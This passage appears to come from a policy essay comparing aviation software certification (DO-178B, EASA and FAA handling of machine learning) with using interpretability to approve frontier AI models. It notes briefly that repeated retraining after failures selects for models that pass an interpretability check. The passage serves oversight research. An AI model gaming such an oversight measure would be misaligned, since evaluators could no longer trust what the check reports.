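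A rule that keeps the interpretability measure out of training is hard to enforce, because a developer who changes the training recipe after every failure is also selecting for models that pass, even if the score is never used in training itself. An outside evaluator could help by keeping some of its measures secret, but developers then couldn't plan for those measures from the start, as they can with aviation's public criteria.

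### Building a record

The committee behind DO-178B could draw on three aircraft programmes when it chose MC/DC. Interpretability has no comparable record of use in approving systems.

Aviation regulators sensibly approach the same problem with machine learning by starting where mistakes matter less. EASA will initially exclude machine learning from Level A and B items, citing limited experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. The draft industry standard also goes no higher than Level C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

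They also describe an early US approval project in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network, in place of a slower algorithm, to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a Level D function, since the pilot makes the decision. It described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on a method for showing compliance. But Level D has no structural coverage objective even for ordinary software, so the project provides no experience with replacing coverage, which developers would first have to do at Level C.

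Progress beyond that is slow. The joint committee had aimed to publish its standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as still under development. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed rules, although its latest draft concept paper already covers advanced automation.

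Frontier developers could build a record faster, because they release new models often and people use them very widely. Before each release, they would have to state which mechanisms they had explained and which they had not. When a model later misbehaved, investigators could check whether the cause lay in the unexplained part. After enough incidents, they would know whether better-explained models fail less often. Aviation has never established whether software held to a higher coverage level fails less often.
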